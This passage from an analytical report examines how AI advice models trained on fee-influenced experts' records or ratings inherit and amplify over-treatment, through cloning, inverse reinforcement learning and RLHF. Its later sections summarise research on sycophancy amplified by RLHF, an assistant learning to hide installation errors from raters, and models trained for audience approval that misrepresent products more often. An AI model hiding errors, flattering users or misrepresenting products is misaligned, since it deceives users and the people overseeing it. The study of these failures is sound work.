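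A field experiment at a large company fits the theory. In randomly chosen cases, an algorithm overrode recruiters' decisions about whom to interview for software jobs. Candidates whom only the algorithm favoured were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer. The gains came from the kinds of candidates whom recruiters had judged unfavourably but inconsistently.

Noise in the recruiter's choices helps Cowgill's algorithm because the algorithm learns from results. A clone of the same recruiter would learn from his choices, so it would pick the weaker candidate 84% of the time, or every time at a very low sampling temperature. Among dentists, noise means that some shallow lesions are left undrilled. A model that tracked those teeth could find that they stayed healthy, but cloning ignores what happens after the decision.

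### Applying the calculation to real rates

A model cloned from the advice the Zurich dentists gave their one test patient would recommend an unneeded filling 28% of the time at temperature 1, 13% at temperature 0.5, and never if it always chose the most likely answer. It is unknown how much of the 28% is inherited bias.

In the Beijing antibiotic experiment, the prescription rate was 63% when the hospital could expect to sell the drug and 12% when it could not. A clone trained on the first set of decisions would inherit a bias of about 52 points. At a temperature of 0.5, the two rates become 75% and 2%, and the bias grows to 73 points. A clone that always chose the most likely answer would prescribe to everybody if trained on the first set and to nobody if trained on the second. If trained on a mixture of the two, it would switch from prescribing to nobody to prescribing to everybody when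 about 74% of the records came from visits in which the hospital could profit.

The last row of the table uses the rate from primary care hospitals in western China, where 72% of visits included something unnecessary. That figure covers whole visits, while a model like Comet predicts one event at a time, which can reverse the result. If doctors ordered each of five unnecessary tests in 22.5% of visits, independently of the others, 72% of visits would include at least one. A clone that chose the most likely answer for each test separately would order none of them. The 100% in the table applies only if the model chooses once per visit between sound and wasteful care.

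All these calculations also assume that the cases are alike, or at least look alike to the model. This holds for an actor who repeats one script but not for ordinary patients. The 31% in the invented example could be an average over two kinds of minor case:

- In 40% of cases the problem looks borderline, and experts over-treat 70% of these clients.
- In the other 60% it looks clearly minor, and they over-treat 5%.

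The average rate of over-treatment in the records is still 31%. But a clone that can distinguish the two kinds of client and always chooses the likeliest answer over-treats every borderline client, or 40% of the total. The low temperature therefore increases over-treatment, even though the overall rate in the records was well below half. This version may be more realistic, since Clemens and Gottlieb found that fees influenced care most for elective procedures, where doctors have more room for judgement.

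Chatbots write advice one word or word fragment at a time, and choosing the most likely next word is only roughly the same as choosing the most likely treatment. If most experts recommend waiting but phrase it in many different ways, while the rest recommend a filling in one standard sentence, the chatbot may recommend the filling.

### Facts that the expert saw and the record lacks

Some decisions that look like over-treatment in the data were correct. A dentist may learn from the patient that a tooth hurts, or feel that its surface has broken, without writing this down. Obermeyer likewise notes in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics* that doctors see signals that are missing from the data.

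Weihs and colleagues illustrate the danger with a game that has four doors. The first has a code lock and gives 1 point to anyone who works out the code. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and the other two each take away 2 points. The good door changes from game to game. An expert who knows which door is good opens it immediately and always gains 2 points. A clone that cannot see what the expert knows learns only that she opens each of the three doors equally often. It picks one of them at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, although it could have gained 1 point by working out the code.

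In a dental version, 20 of 100 patients with identical records told the dentist about pain and needed a filling. An honest dentist filled only those 20 teeth. A clone that samples at a temperature of 1 gives fillings to a random 20% of patients. On average, 16 of the 100 get a filling they do not need, and 16 who need one go without. If the clone always chose the likeliest answer, it would fill no teeth and leave all 20 patients who needed a filling untreated.

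The clone over-treats, but its inherited bias is zero because the dentist had no financial motive and made no mistakes. Recording the pain would help, whereas changing the dentist's pay would not, because fees did not cause the 16 unnecessary fillings.

### When the model knows who is insured

If the training data don't show how the experts were paid, the model learns an average rate of distorted advice and applies it to all clients. If the data contain something that reveals who pays, the model can learn a separate rate for each group. A model trained on records like those in Lu's experiment could learn to overprescribe more often to insured patients. When their hospitals could sell the drugs, doctors gave unneeded prescriptions to 64% of insured patients and 40% of uninsured ones.

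A clone trained on equal numbers of insured and uninsured patients, with a field for insurance, would reproduce the two prescribing rates. If it always chose the most likely answer, it would prescribe the unneeded drug to every insured patient and to no uninsured one. The difference could look like sound medicine to a user who did not know that the patients were otherwise identical.

Removing the insurance field does not remove the bias, because the clone would then learn the average prescribing rate, 52%, for everybody. That is 18 points above the 34% average in visits where the doctor had nothing to gain. The bias would now also affect uninsured patients, who had escaped it with human doctors, and at a low temperature the clone would prescribe the drug to all of them. Lu's samples were small, so the exact figures matter less than the mechanism.

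A model may also infer a patient's insurance from his address, his employer or the clinic he visits. Insurance is related to how much care people seek, as in the programmes that Mullainathan describes, so a higher treatment rate among the insured may reflect better access as well as over-treatment. Claims do not contain the information about patients' need that is required to tell these apart.

### Why agreement with clinicians is a poor test

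Developers often test a medical model by comparing its answers with what clinicians did. If the clinicians in the test have the same financial stake as those who supplied the training data, the model scores higher for sharing their bias.

In the example with 31% over-treatment, the training penalty can also serve as a test score, where lower is better. This score gets worse as the model's advice improves. A clone that recommends the unneeded intensive treatment 31% of the time scores 0.62, a model that matches the salaried experts' 15% scores 0.70, and a model that recommends it only 1% of the time scores 1.43.

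Counting how many of the clinicians' decisions a model matches gives a different result, but an unreliable one. In this example, a model that never over-treats matches 69% of the decisions, the highest possible score. But if the clinicians over-treated 72% of patients, the same model would match only 28% of their decisions, while a model that over-treated everyone would match 72%.

Waxler and colleagues evaluated Comet partly by its agreement with medical records. For 10,000 visits of each of three types, they compared the diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures it predicted with those in the record. If a visit included five tests, two of them useless, a model that listed only the three useful ones would be scored as missing 40% of the recorded tests. This is a reasonable way to test a forecast but a poor way to test advice. Other parts of the evaluation, such as predicting a patient's later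 blood sugar, depend less directly on what doctors chose to do.

Obermeyer objects more broadly that automating human judgement "replicates all the problems in human judgment". He proposes judging a heart attack test by its result, since a negative test has costs and no benefit. By that standard, up to 90% of these tests are wasted, and a model that avoided the waste would disagree with doctors most of the time. Money is unlikely to be the whole reason for the waste. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) found that doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, which incentives alone cannot easily explain. A model rewarded for agreeing with doctors would be rewarded for both mistakes.

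Developers sometimes replace the recorded decision with the majority opinion of a panel. This helps with independent errors but can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose the fee raises the probability that a dentist would fill a borderline lesion from 40% to 60%. If three such dentists decide independently, the probability that the majority favours a filling rises from 35% to 65%. The panel increases the fee's effect from 20 percentage points to 30, so a developer who used its verdicts as the correct answers would be testing the model against a more biased standard than a single dentist's decisions.

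## Inferring the expert's goal: when client welfare and fees can be told apart

A clone repeats what its demonstrators tended to do in similar cases. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers their goal, and a program called a planner then searches for the actions that best achieve it. If a dentist wants her patients to have healthy teeth but sometimes misreads an x-ray late in the day, a system that has learned her goal does not have to repeat her mistakes.

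The method can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these preferences improved route quality by 16–24%. But a dentist, unlike these travellers, chooses for her patient rather than for herself.

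*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot should not simply adopt the goals it infers. If it learns from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, it should not want coffee itself. The paper proposes that the robot should instead try to satisfy the goals of the person it observes. This solves the coffee problem, but a robot that faithfully served the dentist's goals would help her earn fees. The developer wants to serve the patient, whose interests appear in the data only through the dentist's decisions.

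### Writing the fee into the expert's goal

Suppose an expert scores each treatment by taking the client's benefit, as she sees it, and adding her own markup multiplied by a weight *w*. This resembles the earlier model of an expert who cares about her client, except that her choices now contain some randomness. Under the *logit rule*, a standard way to describe such choices, the probability *p* that she recommends the intensive treatment satisfies

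ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w* × *g*.

The left side is the *log-odds*, which is zero when *p* is 50% and negative when *p* is lower. On the right, *g* is the fee gap, and *b* is how much better she thinks the intensive treatment is for the client than the modest one. For a client with a minor problem, *b* should be negative.

Take the fee-paid experts who over-treat 35% of minor cases, and let their fee gap be 1. Their log-odds are −0.62, so *b* and *w* must add up to −0.62. Many pairs of numbers do:

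| Perceived benefit *b* | Weight of the fee *w* | Over-treatment with the fee | Over-treatment without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | 0 | 35% | 35% |
| −1.73 | 1.12 | 35% | 15% |
| −2.94 | 2.33 | 35% | 5% |

All three rows fit the records equally well, and more records from the same experts would only make the −0.62 estimate more precise. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) makes the general point that even infinite data usually do not reveal the complete reward function.

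A developer who leaves fees out of the model has in effect chosen the first row, so the learner counts the influence of fees on the expert's advice as a benefit to the client.

### When a stronger optimiser over-treats more

This error does not always matter. In a one-off decision, a planner that maximises the inferred reward recommends whatever the experts chose most often, as does a clone that always gives the most likely answer. At log-odds of −0.62, the experts chose the modest treatment more often, so over-treatment disappears even though the learner has misjudged the client's benefit.

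Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result. A learner that assumes the logit rule is guaranteed to find the best option only if the demonstrators choose it more often than any other, though not necessarily more than half the time. If 40% of dentists wait, 35% place a filling and 25% fit a crown, the planner waits, even though 60% of the dentists over-treat.

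The planner does worse than the experts when pay has made over-treatment the most common choice. In the Beijing antibiotic experiment, doctors whose hospital could expect to sell the drug prescribed it in 63% of visits. The log-odds of prescribing were 0.55, so a learner that ignored the expected sale would infer that antibiotics help people with cold symptoms, and the planner would prescribe them to everyone.

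Misjudging the benefit can also cause harm later, when circumstances change. Suppose the true *b* is −1.73 and a gentler version of the intensive treatment raises it by 1. At −0.73, the treatment is still a bad idea for minor problems. But a learner that had estimated *b* at −0.62 would now estimate it at 0.38, and the planner would recommend the treatment to every client, while the fee-paid experts themselves would over-treat only 59% of them.

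### Goals, biases and wrong models of the expert

A dentist who drills more when she has few appointments may want the money, or she may want only healthy teeth for her patients and not notice that she judges decay to be deeper on quiet days. In the first case the fee is part of her goal, and in the second it biases how she pursues a different goal.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goal. They describe a person by a goal and a way of turning goals into actions, which includes all her biases. Any goal could produce any behaviour if the person turned goals into actions in a certain way, so the dentist's records alone cannot rule out any goal.

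Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve this kind of problem, because some very simple explanations are absurd. One is that the dentist has no goal and just does what she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does and succeeds perfectly. A third is that she wants the opposite and always fails. They also argue informally, but do not prove, that a realistic account takes longer to state because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

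Watching the dentist in more situations may not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about goals or rationality that it cannot derive from observation. For paid advice, one useful assumption is that the expert's fee does not count as a benefit to the client. With this assumption, a developer can correct for the fee's influence without deciding whether the dentist wants the money or is unconsciously biased by it. The assumption does not correct for her other biases, so if she sincerely but mistakenly believes in early drilling, the learner would still count it as a benefit to the patient.

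The learner also needs a model of how the expert's choices follow from her goals, and any such model will be somewhat wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how heavily the expert discounts the future, it may infer a goal almost unrelated to her real one. For example, a dentist may fill a tooth early because she worries about its condition in ten years. A learner that assumes she thinks only about the next year would have to explain the filling in some other way, perhaps by her wanting the fee. Errors about how random her choices are do much less damage.

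These worst-case results hold when the expert could have almost any goal. Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the range of possible goals may avoid some of them, if the range still includes the true goal. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but better models reduced them.

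### The same cases under two payment regimes

Now add the salaried experts, who over-treat 15% of the same minor cases. Their fee gap is zero, so their log-odds of −1.73 equal *b*. If the fee-paid experts see the client's benefit in the same way, the difference between the two groups must come from the fee:

*w* = −0.62 − (−1.73) ≈ 1.12 per unit of fee gap.

Only the second row of the table fits both groups. With the fee set to zero, the model predicts that the fee-paid experts would over-treat 15% of clients instead of 35%. Pay does not explain the remaining 15%, and we cannot tell from this comparison whether belief, caution or error does.

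In Beijing, doctors prescribed the antibiotic in 12% of visits when the patient planned to buy it elsewhere. That is a log-odds of −2.02, so the prospect of a sale added 2.57. A learner trained on both kinds of visit that separated out the effect of the sale would infer that the antibiotic was a bad choice, and the planner would not prescribe it to anyone.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) analyses an ideal version of this method, in which the observer can change the incentives at will. The person being observed always maximises the sum of a fixed private reward and a known reward that varies from task to task. Suppose the private reward is an expert's *b*, which lies between −1 and 0, and the known reward is a fee gap in the same units. If she still recommends the modest treatment at a gap of 0.5, *b* is below −0.5. If she then switches at a gap of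 0.75, *b* is between −0.75 and −0.5. Each new fee halves the range, so ten fees would locate *b* to within about a thousandth. No developer can set dentists' fees, but past fee changes may provide a few of these tests.

Economists have long estimated similar models. In *structural econometrics*, they infer people's preferences from their choices to predict how those people would act under different rules. Rawat and Rust show that a leading form of inverse reinforcement learning uses nearly the same equations. They give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been very high. The tax had varied so little that Gillingham and colleagues could not directly observe how buyers responded to lower rates, so they estimated buyers' preferences and used them to simulate other taxes. Predicting what experts would advise without a fee is the same kind of problem, but a second payment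 regime supplies the variation that the Danish data lacked.

The calculation depends on several details:

- *The fee gap under a salary may not be zero.* The intensive treatment may cost a salaried expert effort and earn her nothing. If her fee gap is really −0.2, *w* falls to 0.93 and the predicted over-treatment at a gap of zero rises to about 17.5%.
- *The cases must be alike.* Suppose 40% of the minor cases look borderline, and fee-paid experts over-treat 80% of these and 5% of the rest. The average is still 35%. For salaried experts to average 15%, *w* would have to be about 1.94, so pooling the two kinds of case makes the fee look much less influential than it is.
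- *The weight may depend on who pays the bill.* In Lu's experiment, the prospect of a sale added about 1.52 to the log-odds of an unneeded prescription for insured patients and nothing for uninsured ones. One shared weight would correct too little for the first group and too much for the second, although 25 visits per group are too few for precise estimates.

A third payment scheme can test the model. If capitation creates a fee gap of −1, the model predicts that experts paid this way will over-treat about 5% of minor cases. A very different rate would suggest that the fee's effect is not proportional to its size, or that the groups differ in something besides pay.

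### Decisions that affect later decisions

Treatment often involves a series of decisions, which makes the expert's goal harder to infer. A dentist may place a filling because she values the filling itself or because she values the healthier tooth she expects next year. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a *potential*, a number Φ attached to each state, such as the condition of the tooth. If γ is the weight on the next period, the learner cannot distinguish the true reward from

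true reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Both versions lead to the same decisions as long as the treatments' consequences stay the same. They may lead to different recommendations if a new material makes fillings last longer.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) works out when a second expert resolves the ambiguity. The two experts share a reward function, but their actions have different consequences or they discount the future differently. With *n* possible states, the learner has 2*n* unknowns, which are the long-term values of each state to each expert. It can recover the shared reward, apart from a constant that affects no decision, exactly when the experts' choices give 2*n* − 1 independent equations.

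A similar but simpler condition applies to the comparison of payment regimes. The comparison gives two equations in two unknowns, *b* and *w*, and the equations are independent only if the fee gaps differ. A thousand more dentists on the same fee schedule would add no new equation. Rolland and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes a fixed reward and a payment regime changes the reward. The developer has to know the fees and assume that the rest of the reward is the same for both groups.

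Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward if part of the situation, such as the weather or a patient's age, changes regardless of what the expert does. It helps to know what the reward can depend on. In their simulation of a company's investment decisions, which had 400 states, two experts supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations required. When the researchers assumed that the reward depended only on sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover it exactly. A developer might similarly assume that a dentist's reward depends on the patient's pain and costs, the future health of the tooth and the dentist's fee.

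Later fees also count. Suppose a filling earns the dentist 1 today, but if she waits, there is a 30% chance that she will earn the same fee next year. Ignoring discounting, the fee gap between filling now and waiting is 0.7, and the *w* that explains the difference between 35% and 15% is about 1.6 rather than 1.12. The prediction for a dentist without fees stays at 15%.

### Experts who choose to work for a salary

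Experts often choose how they are paid, and this is the biggest threat to the comparison. Suppose dentists who believe in early drilling tend to open their own practices, and would over-treat 22% of minor cases even on a salary. Pay then accounts for only 13 of the 20 percentage points between the groups, and the true *w* is 0.65. A developer who assumed that the groups were otherwise alike would wrongly attribute the other 7 points to the fee, when they come from a difference in belief.

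If salaried dentists simply care less about money, the estimate is still sound, because their fee gap is zero whatever weight they give to fees. But differences in *b*, such as those due to training, skill or concern for patients, can bias the estimate. Someone comparing the Canadian financial advisers with salaried ones, for example, could easily mistake the first group's sincere beliefs for an effect of commissions. Clients can differ too, if people who want more treatment seek out dentists who provide it.

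Following the same experts through a change in pay avoids much of this. Rolland and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which one expert is observed as her environment changes and her goals stay the same. Medicare's 1997 fee changes, for example, affected doctors who had not chosen them. But the doctors responded slowly, so a comparison over the first few months would underestimate *w*. A comparison over many years has the opposite problem, because doctors may also have learned new techniques or changed their minds about old ones.

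Experiments can avoid both problems. In Beijing, the visitor's script determined whether the doctor could expect a sale, so doctors' choice of career cannot explain the fall in prescriptions. But if indifference caused part of the fall, −2.02 reflects more than what the doctors thought best for the patient.

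## Learning from judgements: conflicted experts and uninformed clients as raters

A developer can also ask experts to judge advice instead of giving it. A dentist who compares two chatbot answers about a stranger's tooth earns no fee from either, so she has less reason to favour a filling than she would with her own patient. But years of working for fees may still have influenced the training, habits and beliefs she brings to the task.

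### How a modest majority becomes a firm recommendation

Chatbot makers mostly use preference learning in a form called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They usually fit the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, with the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that the probability *p* that a rater prefers answer A to answer B satisfies

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>.

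Suppose 65% of raters in a minor case prefer the answer that recommends the intensive treatment. That answer's reward is then higher by ln(65/35), or about 0.62. This gap depends only on how often raters chose the answer, but the next stage of training uses it as a measure of how much better the answer is.

In that stage, the developer takes a model that has already learned by imitation and trains it to maximise

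average reward − β × drift.

The drift measures how far the model's answers have moved from its starting point, and β is the penalty weight. Without the penalty, the model would simply learn to give the highest-scoring answer every time. If there are only two possible answers, the best the model can do is

new odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)<sup>1/β</sup>.

The clone in the earlier example initially over-treated 31% of clients with minor problems, or odds of 0.45. The raters' odds are 65/35, or 1.86. With a penalty weight of 1, the new odds are 0.83, so the model over-treats 45% of these clients. With a weight of 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, and the model over-treats more than 99%.

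| Raters who prefer the intensive answer | Over-treatment after training, weight 1 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 52% | 33% | 50% |
| 65% | 45% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 64% | Over 99.99% |

The smaller weight is the realistic one, since developers typically use weights between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which also derives this formula. At a weight of 1, the model would match the raters' 65% only if it had started at 50%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a model that starts lower ends up below the raters' share, as the 45% does here.

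The first row of the table shows why this sharpening can be useful. If most raters recognise that the client needs only the modest treatment, training almost eliminates the over-treatment the model learned from its demonstrators. Slocum and colleagues likewise suggest that overweighting the majority can help when raters disagree because of random error. But overweighting does harm when a shared incentive has led most raters to favour the wrong answer.

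These figures assume that training reaches its optimum, but real training only approximates it. Real chatbots can also choose among many possible answers, and for that case Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that weak training makes a behaviour more common if answers that show it score higher on average. Under stronger training, a few answers with very high scores can decide the outcome, so one persuasive case for a filling might outweigh many clumsy ones. They also find that a model changes little if it was nearly certain at the start, but strong training can overcome this. In the two-answer example with a weight of 0.1, a model that started by over-treating only 1% of clients would end up over-treating 83%.

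Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They wrote questions that contained a user's mistaken belief and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they then sampled several answers from a chatbot and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

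### Raters whose pay the model cannot see

The 65% majority could come from a mixture of raters. Suppose 80% of them work for fees and prefer the intensive answer in 75% of comparisons, while the other 20% are salaried and prefer it in 25%. The reward model receives only the pooled votes. If the fee-paid raters would have judged like the salaried ones had they had no financial stake, a model trained on those judgements would have over-treated 13% of clients at a weight of 1 and almost nobody at 0.1. The raters' pay therefore adds about 32 percentage points to the over-treatment rate at a weight of 1 and nearly 100 at 0.1.

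*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its main example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a little reading but greatly harms the low-income minority. The chatbot learns to do it anyway because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not how much it matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from such comparisons, however many it has.

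If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the reward model will usually still rank the answers by their average benefit. A rater's mood might add this kind of noise, but a fee biases the rater towards one answer.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, then calculate *r*², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. In one test, some raters had judged which answers were more helpful and others which were less harmful. For one version of the method, *r*² was 0.89 on the first group's judgements and 0.77 on the second's, but only 0.53 when the researchers combined them without labelling which were which. A similar drop could alert a developer that dentists disagree about shallow lesions for some unrecorded reason, but it would not show whether the reason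 was pay or which dentists were right. If every rater worked for fees, they might agree with one another, and *r*² would not drop.

Choosing the most skilled raters doesn't solve this problem either. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, note that standard methods treat all feedback as if it came from one person. They trained simulated robots on feedback from four artificial teachers, each reliable on a different part of the task. When the most reliable teacher judged each comparison, the average score on a walking task rose from 259 to 890. But all four teachers judged by the same standard and differed only in how often they made mistakes. A dentist can be excellent at reading x-rays and still favour early drilling, and a method that measures only her reliability would give her more influence.

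### Pay from practice and pay for rating

A rater may have two sources of income that affect her ratings. Her practice pays her for treating patients, which can influence what she thinks good advice is. The developer pays her for rating, which influences how much care she takes.

A dentist who knows that her own patients' fillings are unnecessary gains nothing by recommending one to a stranger, so she might rate answers honestly. A dentist who sincerely believes in early drilling would prefer answers that recommend a filling, regardless of who pays her. The Canadian financial advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves would probably also prefer answers that recommend them. If so, ratings would contain less bias from conscious self-interest than treatment records do, but just as much bias from belief.

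Pay for rating can also lead to careless judgements. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who finds careful work tiring and whose employer cannot see how careful she is. Without checks, she saves effort by choosing at random. If 40% of the judgements in the example were coin flips, the bias would weaken, with the majority for the intensive answer shrinking from 65% to 59%. At a weight of 0.1, the trained model would still over-treat 94% of clients.

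Careless rating may be worse than random choice, however. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in a particular direction in two data sets. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful.

Liu and colleagues propose checking whether a rater agrees with herself, since these comparisons often have no correct answer, and paying her a bonus based on the result. In their model, a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality works better than an all-or-nothing one once there are many checks. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the employer's loss from imperfect monitoring by about three quarters with the rising bonus, but by only a little over half with the all-or-nothing one.

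Such a bonus rewards effort, as Liu and colleagues intended, but a dentist who always prefers the filling would agree with herself perfectly and collect the full amount. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that encourage people to report their opinions truthfully when nobody can verify them. These schemes would not correct a sincere but mistaken belief. Some pay people for matching other people's answers, so a salaried dentist among fee-paid colleagues could lose money by saying that the tooth can wait.

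### Raters who try to steer the model

A rater might also misreport her preferences to change what the model recommends. A single dentist has little to gain from this, but a drug company or a professional association that supplied many of the raters might gain a lot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show how standard training makes this possible. When there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the others. Suppose raters compare three pieces of advice about a shallow lesion, and 55% of them rank waiting first, a filling second and a crown last. The other 45%, who work for fees, prefer the filling, then waiting, then a crown. Waiting wins if they report that ranking honestly, but the filling wins if they pretend to prefer a crown to waiting.

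| Advice | Score if all raters are honest | Score if the 45% misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 77.5% | 55% |
| Filling | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Crown | 0% | 22.5% |

Most raters still say that waiting is better than a filling. The misreporting works by making waiting look worse compared with a crown, which no rater really wants.

A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that existing methods lack this property. In the worst case, a single rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating her preference about a feature of the answers that no other rater cares about. However, with *k* raters, any strategyproof method may achieve only 1/*k* of the greatest possible average benefit. The proof of this limit relies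 on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median, which one extreme report can hardly move. If five raters value thoroughness at 0, 1, 1, 2 and 50, the average is 10.8 but the median is 1. Under certain assumptions, raters gain little by misreporting, and the trained model approaches the best one as the number of raters and the amount of data increase.

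*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses two other strategyproof rules, assuming that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's known features. One rule holds a separate vote on each question and ignores how strongly raters feel. The other picks a rater at random and follows her preferences. In the two-answer example, a majority vote would give every client the intensive recommendation, while the random rule would give it 65% of the time.

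All these rules protect against dishonest ratings, but a conflicted rater can be honest. If three of five dentists sincerely prefer early fillings, the median dentist does too. Kleine Buening and colleagues also aim to satisfy the raters, assuming that these raters represent the people the model should serve, but paid experts don't represent their clients in this way.

### Clients as raters

Clients don't earn fees from the advice they receive, but they can tell only whether the problem is gone. Their approval can therefore penalise under-treatment but not over-treatment.

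In the leaking car example, suppose that 100 owners, half of them with a cracked cooler, follow the advice of one of two models. One model recommends a new cooler to everyone. The other usually gets the diagnosis right but mistakes 5 of the 50 cracked coolers for worn gaskets.

| | Always a new cooler | Follows the diagnosis, with 5 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Owners whose car still leaks | 0 | 5 |
| Owners who got a cooler they didn't need | 50 | 0 |
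| Value lost compared with perfect advice | 200 | 30 |

If owners rate the advice by whether the leak has stopped, the first model gets better ratings, even though it wastes almost seven times as much value.

Owners who also consider the price would be better judges, unless somebody else pays. At prices of 3 and 7, an uninsured owner who knows the odds should choose the cooler only if the chance that his cooler is cracked exceeds 40%. If insurance covers 80% of the bill, that threshold falls to 8%. His rating could then reward over-treatment even if it accurately reflected his own interests.

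Chatbot users often rate an answer before they know whether the advice worked. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that such ratings reward answers that please people in the moment. They want developers to offer a mode trained on later results, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. Later results would help reveal under-treatment, but they may not reveal over-treatment, because a patient with an unneeded filling may have a healthy tooth and no regrets a year later.

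A patient who rates answers to his own question may also favour the one that confirms what he already believes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that models become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. If they are right, a patient convinced that he needs an antibiotic is a worse judge of the answer than another layperson.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to find the users whose ratings deserve more weight. The developer shows each user answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This depends on how the developer decided which model is better. If the developer had judged the models by how well they agreed with doctors who are paid a fee for each treatment, users who rightly rejected unneeded treatment would lose influence.

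### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem of raters who see only part of what an AI system does. Such a rater fills in the rest from her own beliefs, so training rewards the system for how good its work looks to her. In one example, an assistant tries to install software and can hide the error message if the installation fails. If the rater isn't suspicious enough when she sees no message, the assistant learns to hide errors.

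Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this can go wrong:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the system gets higher ratings by making raters overestimate its work more than they would have otherwise.
- *Overjustification* means that the system keeps raters from underestimating its work, but does so at a cost that makes the result worse. In their example, the assistant produces a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that an installation succeeded.

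They prove that if training on such ratings favours a behaviour that is not really the best, that behaviour must involve at least one of the two. The proof assumes that the events fully determine what the rater sees.

Over-treatment can involve misleading the patient, but it doesn't have to. If a model recommends a needless filling and then tells the patient that it saved his tooth, the model is overstating the filling's value. A model that orders a scan to prove to a healthy patient that waiting is safe may be giving him accurate information, but he has to pay for a scan he didn't need.

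A developer can try to correct for what raters cannot see. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed, and found the best behaviour in three, one of them partly by luck. The correction requires knowing what raters believe about what they can't see. Even then, if two courses of events look identical to the rater, her judgements may not contain enough information to show which is better. This limit matters for credence goods. A patient with a filled tooth is in this position, and more ratings from patients like him would not help.

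### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models to win an audience's approval. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. A model wrote two pitches for each product, and another language model played 20 customers, who each said what they thought and chose one. The customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check them against the product descriptions.

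El and Zou trained each model in two ways. One method taught it to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred, and the other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. Neither used a separate reward model. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products and had GPT-4o look for claims that misrepresented the product.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
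|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

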